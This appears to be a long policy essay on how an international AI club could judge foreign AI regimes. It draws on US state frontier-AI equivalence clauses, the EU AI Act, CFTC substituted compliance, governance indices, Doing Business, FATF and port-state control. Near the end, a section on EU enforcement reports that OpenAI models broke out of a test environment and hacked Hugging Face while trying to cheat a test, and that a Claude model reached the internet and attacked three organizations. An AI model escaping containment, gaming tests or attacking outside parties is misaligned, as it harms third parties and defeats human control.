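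Illinois has an audit condition because a federal rule can stand in for the whole Act there. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, the one duty that sets Illinois apart. If a federal rule without audits could replace the Act, developers would choose the federal route and avoid that duty. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition said that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Accepting a federal rule without audits would have restored much of that blind trust.

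California and New York have no audit to protect. New York's bill originally required one and California's expert working group recommended the idea, but neither final law includes it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. (How much an audit can establish about a developer is a separate question.)

Even a carefully written equivalence clause can be hard to apply. A federal rule qualifies in Illinois only if it requires audits of developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least equivalent to the state's own. But the Illinois audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor would examine incidents only through the commitments about them in the developer's framework. Officials would therefore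 have to judge whether a federal audit of incident reporting is equivalent to one that Illinois barely requires. The clause's scope is also unclear. The Act refers to compliance "with this Act", but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* takes the clause to cover only the Act's corresponding requirements. On that reading, a developer that used a federal rule with no whistleblower provisions would still have to provide the whistleblower channel that Illinois requires.

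No state appears to have designated a federal substitute yet, so the best-drafted equivalence tests in AI law seem never to have produced a decision. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file their reports in California, links to a working portal but lists no federal substitute. In July, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treated a qualifying federal framework as something the federal government might adopt one day, as did Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, and *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that New York's office had just made that hire.

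These clauses recognize only federal law, so a developer that fully complies with the EU's code gets no credit for it in California, New York or Illinois. An official looks at what the federal rule "imposes or states" and what its drafters intended, but not at whether anybody enforces it. California can leave enforcement out because its attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the federal rule even if the federal government does nothing. A club would have more trouble copying this, because its members' courts would have to establish that a foreign developer broke a foreign rule, probably with evidence held abroad, and the foreign government might not help.

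One American bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, does refer to foreign rules. Despite its name, it is separate from SB 315. It would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer must publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree "to be bound by" the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The legislature would have accepted the European requirements in advance, so no official would have to compare them with the Illinois ones. But the clause depends on the developer's agreement to be bound, and doesn't specify what happens to the shield if the developer then breaks that agreement.

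### What the EU recognizes from abroad

The EU AI Act has no procedure for recognizing a foreign AI regime as equivalent. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must meet the Act's duties and normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. It can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a European standard once one exists, or other adequate means that the Commission accepts. It could presumably submit the documents it wrote for California as part of its evidence, but the Commission would still judge them against the Act's duties, and California's assessment of the documents would carry no legal weight.

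Article 39 of the EU AI Act recognizes foreign inspectors. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools and AI in medical devices, need a check by a "notified body", an organization authorized by an EU government to assess products. A body in another country can do this work if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements for inspectors or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under these conditions, a Japanese laboratory could test a Japanese product for the European market.

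This saves the manufacturer a second inspection, but the Japanese laboratory would be applying European rules. The EU would have judged only the laboratory's competence, without assessing Japanese AI law. Article 39 also does not apply to frontier models, because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models under the Act. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries for products such as machinery and telecoms equipment, but none appears to cover the AI Act.

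An AI club might still find the distinction useful. Judging whether a foreign testing institute is competent is much easier than judging whether a foreign legal system is good enough, and members might agree about the institute even if they disagree about the country's laws. But every applicant would have to accept the club's own rules, which large states are unlikely to do.

### Substituted compliance in derivatives regulation

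Financial regulators have gone further in accepting foreign rules that differ from their own. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, including swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave it authority over swap dealers, including foreign ones that do enough business with Americans. A dealer in London then faced British and American rules on the same subjects. Under "substituted compliance", the CFTC treats the dealer's compliance with the British rule as compliance with the American one.

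For rules on capital, the money a dealer must hold to absorb losses, the procedure begins when a dealer, a trade association or a foreign regulator applies. The applicant submits the foreign rules and explains how they serve the purposes of the American ones. The CFTC then considers the scope and objectives of the foreign rules, whether they achieve comparable outcomes, and whether the foreign regulator can supervise firms and enforce the rules. The three American AI statutes include no similar test of a foreign regulator's ability to enforce its rules.

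In June 2024 the CFTC decided that British capital rules were comparable to its own for a group of swap dealers that are not banks. A clause-by-clause comparison would have shown at least two gaps. One was that American rules require such a dealer to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of the margin on its uncleared swaps (those that do not pass through a clearing house), and the British rules had no such requirement. The CFTC accepted this gap, reasoning that other British capital charges and buffers guarded against the same losses.

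The CFTC did not accept the other gap, which was that the fixed British minimum for high-quality capital was far below the American floor of $20 million. It therefore made its finding conditional on each dealer holding at least $20 million. The dealers also have to send the CFTC regular financial reports in dollars, warn it promptly if their capital runs low, and tell it about material changes to the British rules. The CFTC kept the power to examine the dealers and take enforcement action.

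An AI club could borrow the use of conditions. If a foreign law matched the club's in most respects but gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the club could accept the law and require developers who sell to its members to report within 72 hours, without the foreign parliament having to amend anything. The duty to report changes in the law would also be worth copying, since AI statutes change fast. CSIS found in mid-2026 that "kill switch" requirements, under which a developer must be able to shut a model down completely, had lost support in the states. By September, Spangler reports, New York's governor was saying that the state could require a kill switch.

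The CFTC's test of outcomes would be harder to borrow. The CFTC inferred what the rules would probably achieve from what they require, rather than comparing how many British and American dealers had failed. That inference is fairly safe for bank-style capital, because regulators have studied financial failures for decades and both countries' rules grew out of the same international standards. But suppose a foreign state has no rule on publishing safety frameworks, though it lets its regulator inspect developers without notice. Reasonable experts could disagree completely about whether that produces comparable safety, and there is little experience to settle the question. The CFTC could also close the gap in capital by setting a number, whereas a club that doubted a foreign country's safeguards against AI-assisted weapons design would have no figure to write into its conditions.

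### What a match in text is worth

Text is useful as evidence partly because statutes are public. An applicant can see exactly why a club turned it down and argue back, and outsiders can catch mistakes. CSIS lists Illinois among the states where developers typically have 15 days to report an incident, but anyone can confirm in a few minutes that the Act as passed gives them 72 hours. A mistake in a confidential inspection report would be much harder to find. Comparison is also quick. Within weeks of the Illinois bill's passage, several law firms had published comparisons of the three state laws, and they agreed on nearly everything.

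But text is also easy to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three states as using one regulatory template, and a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center calls them an apparently "intentionally coordinated set". Among American states this is harmless and probably helpful, because developers can run one compliance programme. A foreign government seeking club access, though, could translate the same template and pass it into law without intending its regulator to enforce it.

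Such a government could also adjust the definitions, which readers tend to skim. If its leading developer had revenue of $3 billion, it could copy SB 53 but raise the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion. The copy would contain every duty in the original, but the safety framework would apply to nobody. An exact copy could also leave a gap. All three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If the state itself develops or directs the country's most capable models, a faithful translation of that phrase could exempt the models the club worries about most. The club's lawyers would therefore have to apply the statute to actual developers and models, as in the table of three hypothetical developers above, before they counted any duty as a match.

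Comparing the texts would reveal a law that requires little, but not one that is rarely enforced, and a regulator can leave a strict statute unenforced for years. Comparison also works badly when two regimes regulate in different ways. Chinese rules, for example, can require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a public launch. California's SB 53 has no similar requirement, while its duty to publish a safety framework may have no direct Chinese counterpart. A clause-by-clause table would show gaps on both sides without showing which regime constrains developers more.

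A comparison limited to AI laws can miss both weak and strong powers that a government holds under other laws. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. Anyone comparing AI rules that month would have found no binding federal safety requirement for frontier models. But on 12 June, CSIS notes, the government used export controls to block non-Americans from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A club that relied on legal text would have to look beyond statutes with "artificial intelligence" in the title and ask each applicant which other laws it could use against a dangerous model.

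## Scoring countries with governance indices

A governance index scores a country on many facts, such as its statutes, its testing institutes and its record of investigations, so it can cover much that a comparison of AI laws leaves out. If the score were sound, a club could set a minimum and admit every country that reached it, much as Nordhaus would do with a carbon price.

### An assessment of 24 countries

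The closest thing to such an index appeared in November 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assess how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The World Internet Conference, an international organization founded in 2022 and headquartered in Beijing, published the work.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference. Outside contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the safety organization SaferAI. The 24 countries include China, the United States and the United Kingdom. An American-led club would be very unlikely to let this group decide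 China's application, however good the group's work is.

The framework has six dimensions, divided into 22 secondary indicators and then into 130 tertiary ones. Each tertiary indicator is a factual yes-or-no question, such as whether a national AI strategy exists. Researchers look for the answers in legal databases, government announcements, membership lists and other public sources. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions count if they took place after the start of 2024. The answers determine a tier for each secondary indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D.

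The assessment does not combine its tiers into an overall score for any country, and it warns readers not to treat it as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". A club that wanted a single score would have to calculate one despite that warning.

Countries in tier S or A have what the authors call "relatively stable arrangements". The share of assessments at that level varies a good deal by dimension:

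| Dimension | Share in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Sixteen of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for setting standards. Only six did so for reporting incidents, and five for controlling deployment, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw an AI system. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11.

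Governments seem to have created committees and standards faster than they have learned to test models or check what developers do. A club worried about regimes that are equivalent only on paper should expect this gap. Some of it may come from the scoring method, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the listed sources. A state that inspects developers in secret would look the same as one that never inspects them.

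### How a country earns a tier

Indicator 5.3 concerns agentic AI systems, or agents. Six yes-or-no facts feed into it, and the rule for combining them is as follows:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Official requirements specifically for agents, including limits on their permissions and human oversight of risky operations; published agent logs or similar records from a domestic firm or institution; and regulatory action on a specific agent product |
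| A | Official requirements specifically for agents, including either limits on permissions or human oversight; and regulatory action on a specific agent product |
| B | Official requirements specifically for agents |
| C | Any one of: a human-oversight requirement, a law dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users, or published agent logs |
| D | Anything less |

About a third of the countries reached tier S or A. A country would reach tier A, for example, if a ministry issued guidance requiring a human to approve any payment an agent makes and the national cybersecurity agency posted a warning about one agent product. It would qualify even if no developer had read the guidance, and a published warning counts as much as an order to correct the product.

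Now suppose a second country has no document on agents, but its consumer regulator has used a general law to make ten companies fix dangerous agents. The regulator's orders satisfy only one of the six facts, regulatory action, which doesn't count without an official document on agents. The country is therefore placed in tier D unless it meets one of the conditions for tier C. Most people would say the second country constrains developers more than the first.

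Tier S also requires someone in the country to publish agent logs or technical descriptions of how agents' actions can be traced, so a state with no agent developers will probably miss this top tier however strict its rules are.

The design has two strengths. Its implementation indicators require a record of an action, not just the adoption of a rule. Its tiers also work as gates, so a country cannot make up for having no incident reporting by attending more conferences. Its weakness is that very little activity can satisfy an indicator, so one investigation opened since 2024 counts the same as fifty.

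The fact closest to a club's concern is number 1.1.2, whether a country has mandatory obligations in force for "general-purpose, generative or frontier AI models". Even this puts a duty to test for help with biological weapons in the same category as a duty on an ordinary image generator. It also disappears into the tier for laws and policies. A country can reach tier A there with a rule on labelling AI-generated content and one open investigation into an AI product, without placing any safety duty on a frontier developer. (China's filing scheme, similarly, would count towards the indicators on deployment control and registration whatever officials did with the filings.)

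### What other indices measure

Other current indices are further from what a club needs. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. One pillar is a country's level of AI development, so a strong research sector can raise its total score. In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, released an index that ranked the United States first and China second. China's best score among the index's four dimensions was for inclusiveness, but spreading the benefits of AI widely does not make a frontier model safer.

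Readiness indices mostly measure a country's ability to use AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, says in *AI Ready* (2026) that its framework is meant to measure the ability to benefit from AI. The framework covers factors such as data, infrastructure and skills, and countries can use it to assess themselves, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*. The Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights is mainly about how well governments could use AI in public services. The World Internet Conference's *Report on the Evaluation Indicator Framework of Digital-intelligence Government Governance* (2026) covers public services, infrastructure and public participation. The Global Index on Responsible AI is closer to regulation but emphasizes human rights.

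None of these indices appears to score binding safety duties on frontier developers separately. A club could build its own index of those duties, but it would still have to work out how to measure their stringency.

### Why stringency is hard to measure

Environmental economists have worked on this for decades to find out whether strict rules drive factories abroad. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that the main difficulty is conceptual and that more data would not remove it. Each of the four obstacles they identify has a counterpart in AI.

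One difficulty is that stringency has several dimensions. A country may be strict about sulphur and lax about water pollution. An AI regime may likewise be strict about publishing safety frameworks and lax about protecting model weights from theft.

Industrial composition matters because firms in dirty industries spend more on compliance under the same rules. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, found that it explained much of the difference in compliance costs between American states. The remedy is to divide a state's actual spending by what its industries would spend at national average rates:

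stringency = actual cost ÷ Σ (output of industry *i* × national cost per dollar of output in industry *i*)

Suppose refineries nationally spend $20 on compliance per $1,000 of output, and food factories spend $2. In a state where refining makes up 80 percent of output and food the rest, predicted spending is $16.40 per $1,000. Firms there actually spend $15, so the ratio of actual to predicted spending is 0.91. In a second state, where refining makes up 10 percent, predicted spending is $3.80 and actual spending is $5, for a ratio of 1.32. The second state is stricter, even though its firms spend a third as much per $1,000 of output.

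An AI club could not easily make this correction. The national averages come from thousands of plants in many states, while only a handful of companies, mostly in a few countries, train frontier models.

Simultaneity means that rules and the industry they govern affect each other. A city with terrible air may adopt strict limits for that reason, and a naive comparison would then associate strict rules with pollution. In AI, states with frontier developers have more reason to write frontier rules, and those that passed in America mirrored industry practice. The same problem affects the assessment of 24 countries, because a country can improve its record by handling an actual AI incident, and a country with no incidents doesn't have that opportunity.

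The last obstacle, capital vintage, arises because environmental rules are often stricter for new plants than for old ones. A tough standard for new power stations can keep dirty old ones running longer. The EU AI Act similarly gives developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Two countries with the same statute could therefore differ greatly in the share of their models that currently have to comply with it.

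Brunel and Levinson proposed a measure based on emissions data in *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, an earlier version of the work, but AI has no equivalent data.

The OECD built a composite index instead. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes the index as a simplification of a multidimensional reality, but reports fairly high correlations with other measures, including surveys of perceived policy strictness. This is encouraging, although measures can agree because they share the same faults. Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) updated the index in *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*. The new version gives equal weight to three groups of policies: market-based policies such as carbon taxes, non-market policies such as emission limits, and support for clean technology. A government can therefore raise its stringency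 score by spending more on research, without requiring anything of polluters. Still, many of the OECD's inputs are quantities, such as tax rates and pollutant limits, while the inputs available for an AI index are mostly yes-or-no facts.

### How the weights decide who gets in

Any composite index needs weights, and with a threshold they can decide who gets access. Two invented countries have the following scores out of 100:

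| | Laws and institutions | Testing and enforcement | Total at 50:50 | Total at 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Country Q | 50 | 70 | 60 | 62 |

Suppose country P has good statutes and a weak regulator, and country Q has the reverse. P scores higher if the index weights all its components equally, but Q scores higher if testing and enforcement count for 60 percent of the total. A club with a threshold of 61 would admit only P under the first weighting and only Q under the second, although nothing in either country had changed.

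The order flips when the weight on laws falls below three sevenths (about 43 percent). Nobody has evidence that the correct weight is above or below that figure. To find the correct weight, researchers would need to know how much each element reduces the harm from AI. If they knew that, the club could estimate harm directly and would have little need for an index. Members would probably argue for the weights that favoured their friends.

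Weighting all indicators equally doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights, because each topic's weight then depends on how many indicators it was divided into. In the assessment of 24 countries, verification and compliance has three secondary indicators, while coordinated governance and capacity building has four. A simple average of all 22 would give verification 14 percent of the total and coordination 18 percent. Few people who wanted to keep dangerous models out would choose those proportions.

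If one country scores at least as high as another on every dimension, no set of non-negative weights can rank it lower. A club could rely on such cases, but with six or more dimensions they will be rare among countries near the threshold.

### The Doing Business rankings

The best-documented case of governments competing over an index is the World Bank's Doing Business report, first published in 2004. The 2019 edition ranked 190 countries by 41 indicators on 10 topics, drawing on about 490,000 data points a year, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*.

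Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, reviewed the method for the Bank. Its staff asked lawyers, accountants and officials in each country how long an imaginary firm would need to complete a procedure if it obeyed every rule. For the tax questions the firm made ceramic flower pots and had 60 employees. The Bank converted each answer *y* into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (worst − *y*) ÷ (worst − best)

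Here "best" and "worst" are benchmarks taken from countries' results. The Bank averaged the scores within each topic, averaged the 10 topic scores and ranked countries by the result. Both averages used equal weights, which Alfaro and colleagues call arbitrary. They also point out that somebody had to decide "which way is up" on each indicator. Lower taxes, for example, are good for the flower-pot firm but not necessarily for the country.

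The rankings mattered to governments. They featured in national election campaigns, and the Bank's evaluators linked them to $15.5 billion of lending. Some countries made useful reforms, but Alfaro and colleagues report that others changed minor technical rules that could move their rank with little effort. Bank staff also said they believed officials in several countries had told the local experts how to answer.

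Small changes were attractive because countries' totals were bunched in the middle of the range, where a small gain could raise a country's rank. If a topic has four equally weighted parts, one of which measures days on a scale from 0 to 100, cutting a procedure from 20 days to 15 adds five points to that part, 1.25 to the topic and 0.125 to the total. In the 2018 edition, a difference of less than one point in China's total made a difference of seven places in its rank.

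China gained those places improperly. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank hired, describes how it happened. In October 2017 the finished report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital, in which China was expected to play a key role, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking. Aides to the Bank's president asked the team to simulate adding Hong Kong's data to China's. After senior managers dropped that idea, a small group looked for data points open to "reasonable question". It changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China returned to 78th.

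One of the three changes was a judgement about how much credit to give a Chinese law on secured loans. The change was easy to defend because experts disagreed about the law's effect. An AI index would require many such judgements, for instance on whether a piece of guidance really requires human oversight.

Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from the Bank's then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, played a key role. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her part. The investigators found no evidence that the Bank's president had directly ordered improper changes, and said their report did not imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials.

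In the 2020 edition, staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country, and withheld credit for reforms in Azerbaijan. The Saudi change led to a matching change for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. With corrected data, Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved countries and the Emirates would have stayed 16th, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

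The Bank also sold advice to governments, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, on how to improve their scores. Alfaro and colleagues called this an apparent conflict of interest. An AI club would face the same problem if the institute that scored applicants also charged them for help with safety rules.

After staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, the Bank suspended Doing Business. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections and still planned to release the next edition. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing the report. Its replacement, Business Ready, adds surveys of firms and does not publish a single overall ranking. Two outside panels, in 2013 and 2021, had recommended abolishing the aggregate ranking. The Bank rejected the 2013 advice partly because it thought somebody else would compute a ranking from the published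 scores anyway. The same could happen to any AI assessment that publishes tiers.

### Rules on paper and the experience of firms

Even with honest data, the legal time for a procedure would have given investors almost no indication of the actual time. The Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which asked managers how long procedures had taken them. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett 2015) compared their answers with the legal times. According to a summary by Alfaro and colleagues, the two measures of the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated across countries.

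An earlier study of African countries, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), suggests why. It found that the gap between law and practice grew with the formal burden. Where a permit legally takes 300 days, a firm has a strong reason to pay or plead for an exception, and officials have something valuable to sell. According to *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues), the legal scores assume that firms get clearances by following the rules and that the state actually checks before granting them.

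This is worrying because a club would give the most credit to the heaviest formal duties, where the African evidence shows the widest gap. The comparison is imperfect, since most of the evidence comes from developing countries and routine permits, while a frontier developer is a large company that journalists and rival governments watch closely. A regulator would have trouble exempting it quietly. But such a developer may matter so much to its government that it has more bargaining power than any ordinary firm. The club could not find this out from a survey, because a country with only one or two developers has too few to average. It would have to examine each firm individually.

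### Screening applicants without a threshold

An index is most useful for deciding what to investigate. An applicant in tier D for incident reporting, for example, should have to explain how its regulator learns about accidents. The regulator may have a confidential channel, or it may not learn about them at all. The club should question applicants with high scores too.

Scores can also show gaps that many countries share. Since only six of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents, a club that required such arrangements immediately would exclude most potential members. It might instead phase in the requirement or pay for a shared reporting system.

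A hard threshold for access would undermine much of this. Doing Business brought governments prestige and, in some cases, loans, which was enough to produce coaching and pressure. Access to the club's markets could be worth far more, and a single point or tier could decide whether a country gets any of it.

Gaming an index would also be easy. Suppose the club required tier A for laws, incident reporting and agents. A government could pass a labelling rule for AI-generated images and open one investigation. It could create an online form for incidents, make reporting compulsory and publish how it handled one case. It could also issue guidance on human oversight of agents and a warning about one product. All of this might take a dozen civil servants a few months, and the country's frontier developer could go on training and releasing models as before.

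## Enforcement records and regimes that comply only on paper

A government could earn good marks on an index in a few months, but several years of real inspections would be much harder to produce on demand. An enforcement record covers the inspections a regulator has carried out, the fines it has imposed, the releases it has blocked, and the incident reports it has received and followed up. It should also include staff and budget, which limit how much the regulator could have done.

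### Why raw counts mislead

A regulator that has fined nobody may be supervising very careful firms, or it may not be looking. In rough terms,

fines = breaches × share the regulator detects × share of those it punishes

Suppose developers in one country commit five breaches in a year, and developers in another commit 80. If each country's regulator detects and fines four, both report the same number of fines, even though the first caught most of the breaches and the second caught only 5 percent. A regulator that developers greatly fear might report no fines, because nobody would dare to break the rules.

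Other counts are just as ambiguous. Incident reports increase when models become more dangerous, but also when a regulator makes reporting easy and firms trust the regulator. A blocked release may point to a strict regulator or to a reckless developer. If officials persuade a developer to fix a model a month before launch, the record will show no block, even though the early fix is probably the best result available. An inspection can be anything from a two-hour visit to a month of testing with full access to the model.

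Staff numbers are harder to misread, at least when they are low. A regulator with three officials cannot have examined ten frontier models thoroughly. A staff of thirty could have, but they may have spent the year on other work, such as writing guidance.

### Two ratings for money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries review each country's system and, under FATF's *Methodology* (2013), judge technical compliance and effectiveness separately.

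| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors judge | Laws, powers and institutions, against 40 recommendations | Whether the system works, against 11 outcomes |
| Typical question | Does the law require banks to identify their customers? | Do investigators pursue money laundering, and do courts punish it? |
| Ratings, best to worst | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant | High, substantial, moderate, low |

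Assessors can judge much of a country's technical compliance from documents. They judge effectiveness by visiting the country, interviewing officials and bankers, and examining statistics and case files.

The two ratings differ widely. FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. The gap was clearest in the rules on who really owns a company. About half of the 120 countries assessed had adequate laws on this, but only 9 percent were getting adequate results. According to a summary on JD Supra, countries had largely treated reform as a "check the box" exercise. The problem has lasted, with a later FATF update finding major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing in nearly 70 percent of jurisdictions, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes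 for financial compliance*.

Shufti's *State of Global AML Compliance* (2025) reduces all this to an "effectiveness gap" of nearly 60 percent. Shufti sells compliance software, and the figure depends on converting verbal grades into scores, so it deserves less weight than the ratings.

By late 2021, the Cayman Islands' laws were compliant or largely compliant with all 40 FATF recommendations. But assessors had rated its performance in practice low or moderate on most of the 11 outcomes, and FATF had put it on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. FATF wanted it to punish firms that filed false ownership information and to prosecute more kinds of money laundering. It stayed on the list until October 2023, almost two years after it had fixed its laws.

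An AI club could easily copy FATF's two ratings, but it would struggle to assign the second, for effectiveness, because it would have fewer enforcement records to examine. Even a small financial centre produces hundreds of suspicious-transaction reports and a steady flow of investigations for FATF's assessors to review. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, which is the outcome FATF cares about most, so its assessors infer effectiveness largely from what investigators, supervisors and courts do.

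### Seafarers' papers and ships' detentions

Shipping has a similar gap between documents and practice. The country where a merchant ship is registered, called its flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety and its officers' qualifications. Some flag states take this responsibility seriously, but others mostly just collect registration fees.

In 1995 governments amended the international convention on seafarers' training to require each of them to explain in detail how it ensured compliance. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, reviews this information and publishes a list of "confirmed Parties", often called the white list, according to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*. The reviewers worked from documents, and more than 70 countries passed in the first round in 2000, including the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers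 of seafarers. EU inspectors who visited Philippine maritime schools from 2006 onwards found serious deficiencies, and the European Commission didn't settle until 2023 that the country's certificates would stay recognised.

Port inspections produce a different kind of evidence. Inspectors board foreign ships and detain any with serious faults until the owner repairs them. The Paris MoU, an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, uses three years of inspection results to put flag states, the countries where ships are registered, on a White, Grey or Black List.

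Its method starts from a norm of 7 percent, meaning that about 7 in 100 inspections should end in detention. A flag with a few detentions too many may just have been unlucky, so the method allows a margin for chance. For *N* inspections and a norm *p*, the limits are

Black List: more than *Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) detentions

White List: fewer than *Np* − 0.5 − 1.645 √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) detentions

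The factor 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95 percent. Flags between the limits go on the Grey List. The formula applies only to flags with at least 30 inspections (Paris MoU 2026, explanatory notes).

Togo had 213 inspections between 2023 and 2025. The norm for that many inspections is 15 detentions, and the margin for chance raises the limit to 22. Togo had 28, so it is on the Black List. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had 19 detentions in 245 inspections, which is slightly above the norm but well within the margin, so it is on the Grey List.

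The Paris MoU ranks flags within the lists by changing the norm in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. Cameroon came last in the ranking for the year from July 2026, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections (Paris MoU, 2026). It would have been on the Black List even if the norm had been 25 percent.

Hansa reports that the ranking covers 69 flags, with 40 on the White List and ten on the Black List, and feeds into every ship's risk profile. Ships with worse profiles are likely to be inspected more often, which takes up their owners' time and money, so a flag state has a commercial reason to care about its ranking. Cyprus has responded as the Paris MoU would want. It publishes a 51-page analysis of its ships' detentions and urges owners to work on the common faults, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026). But a registry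 can also improve its record by expelling its worst ships, which then sail on under another flag.

Vanuatu and Viet Nam were both on the IMO's first white list in 2000, and both are on the Paris Black List now. The two lists are consistent because the first concerns training and the second mostly concerns the condition of ships. Detentions are an imperfect measure because inspectors choose ships they already suspect, but a port official deciding which ship to board would still learn more from them than from the white list.

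Port inspection records are hard for a flag state to fake because the inspectors work for other governments. An AI regulator, by contrast, compiles its own enforcement record, so a club should give more weight to evidence from outside the applicant's government, such as a court judgment against that government or a developer's complaint that it delayed a launch.

### Four months of EU enforcement

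The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, and finally to ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

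The office began by sending formal requests for documents on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

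By then the AI Office had a serious incident to deal with. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

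*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort. By 6 December, the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was assessing their replies. It was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

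It would be unfair to read much into the lack of fines. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases quickly under its law on large online platforms but fined nobody in the first year. The first fine under that law, against X, came two years after the case opened.

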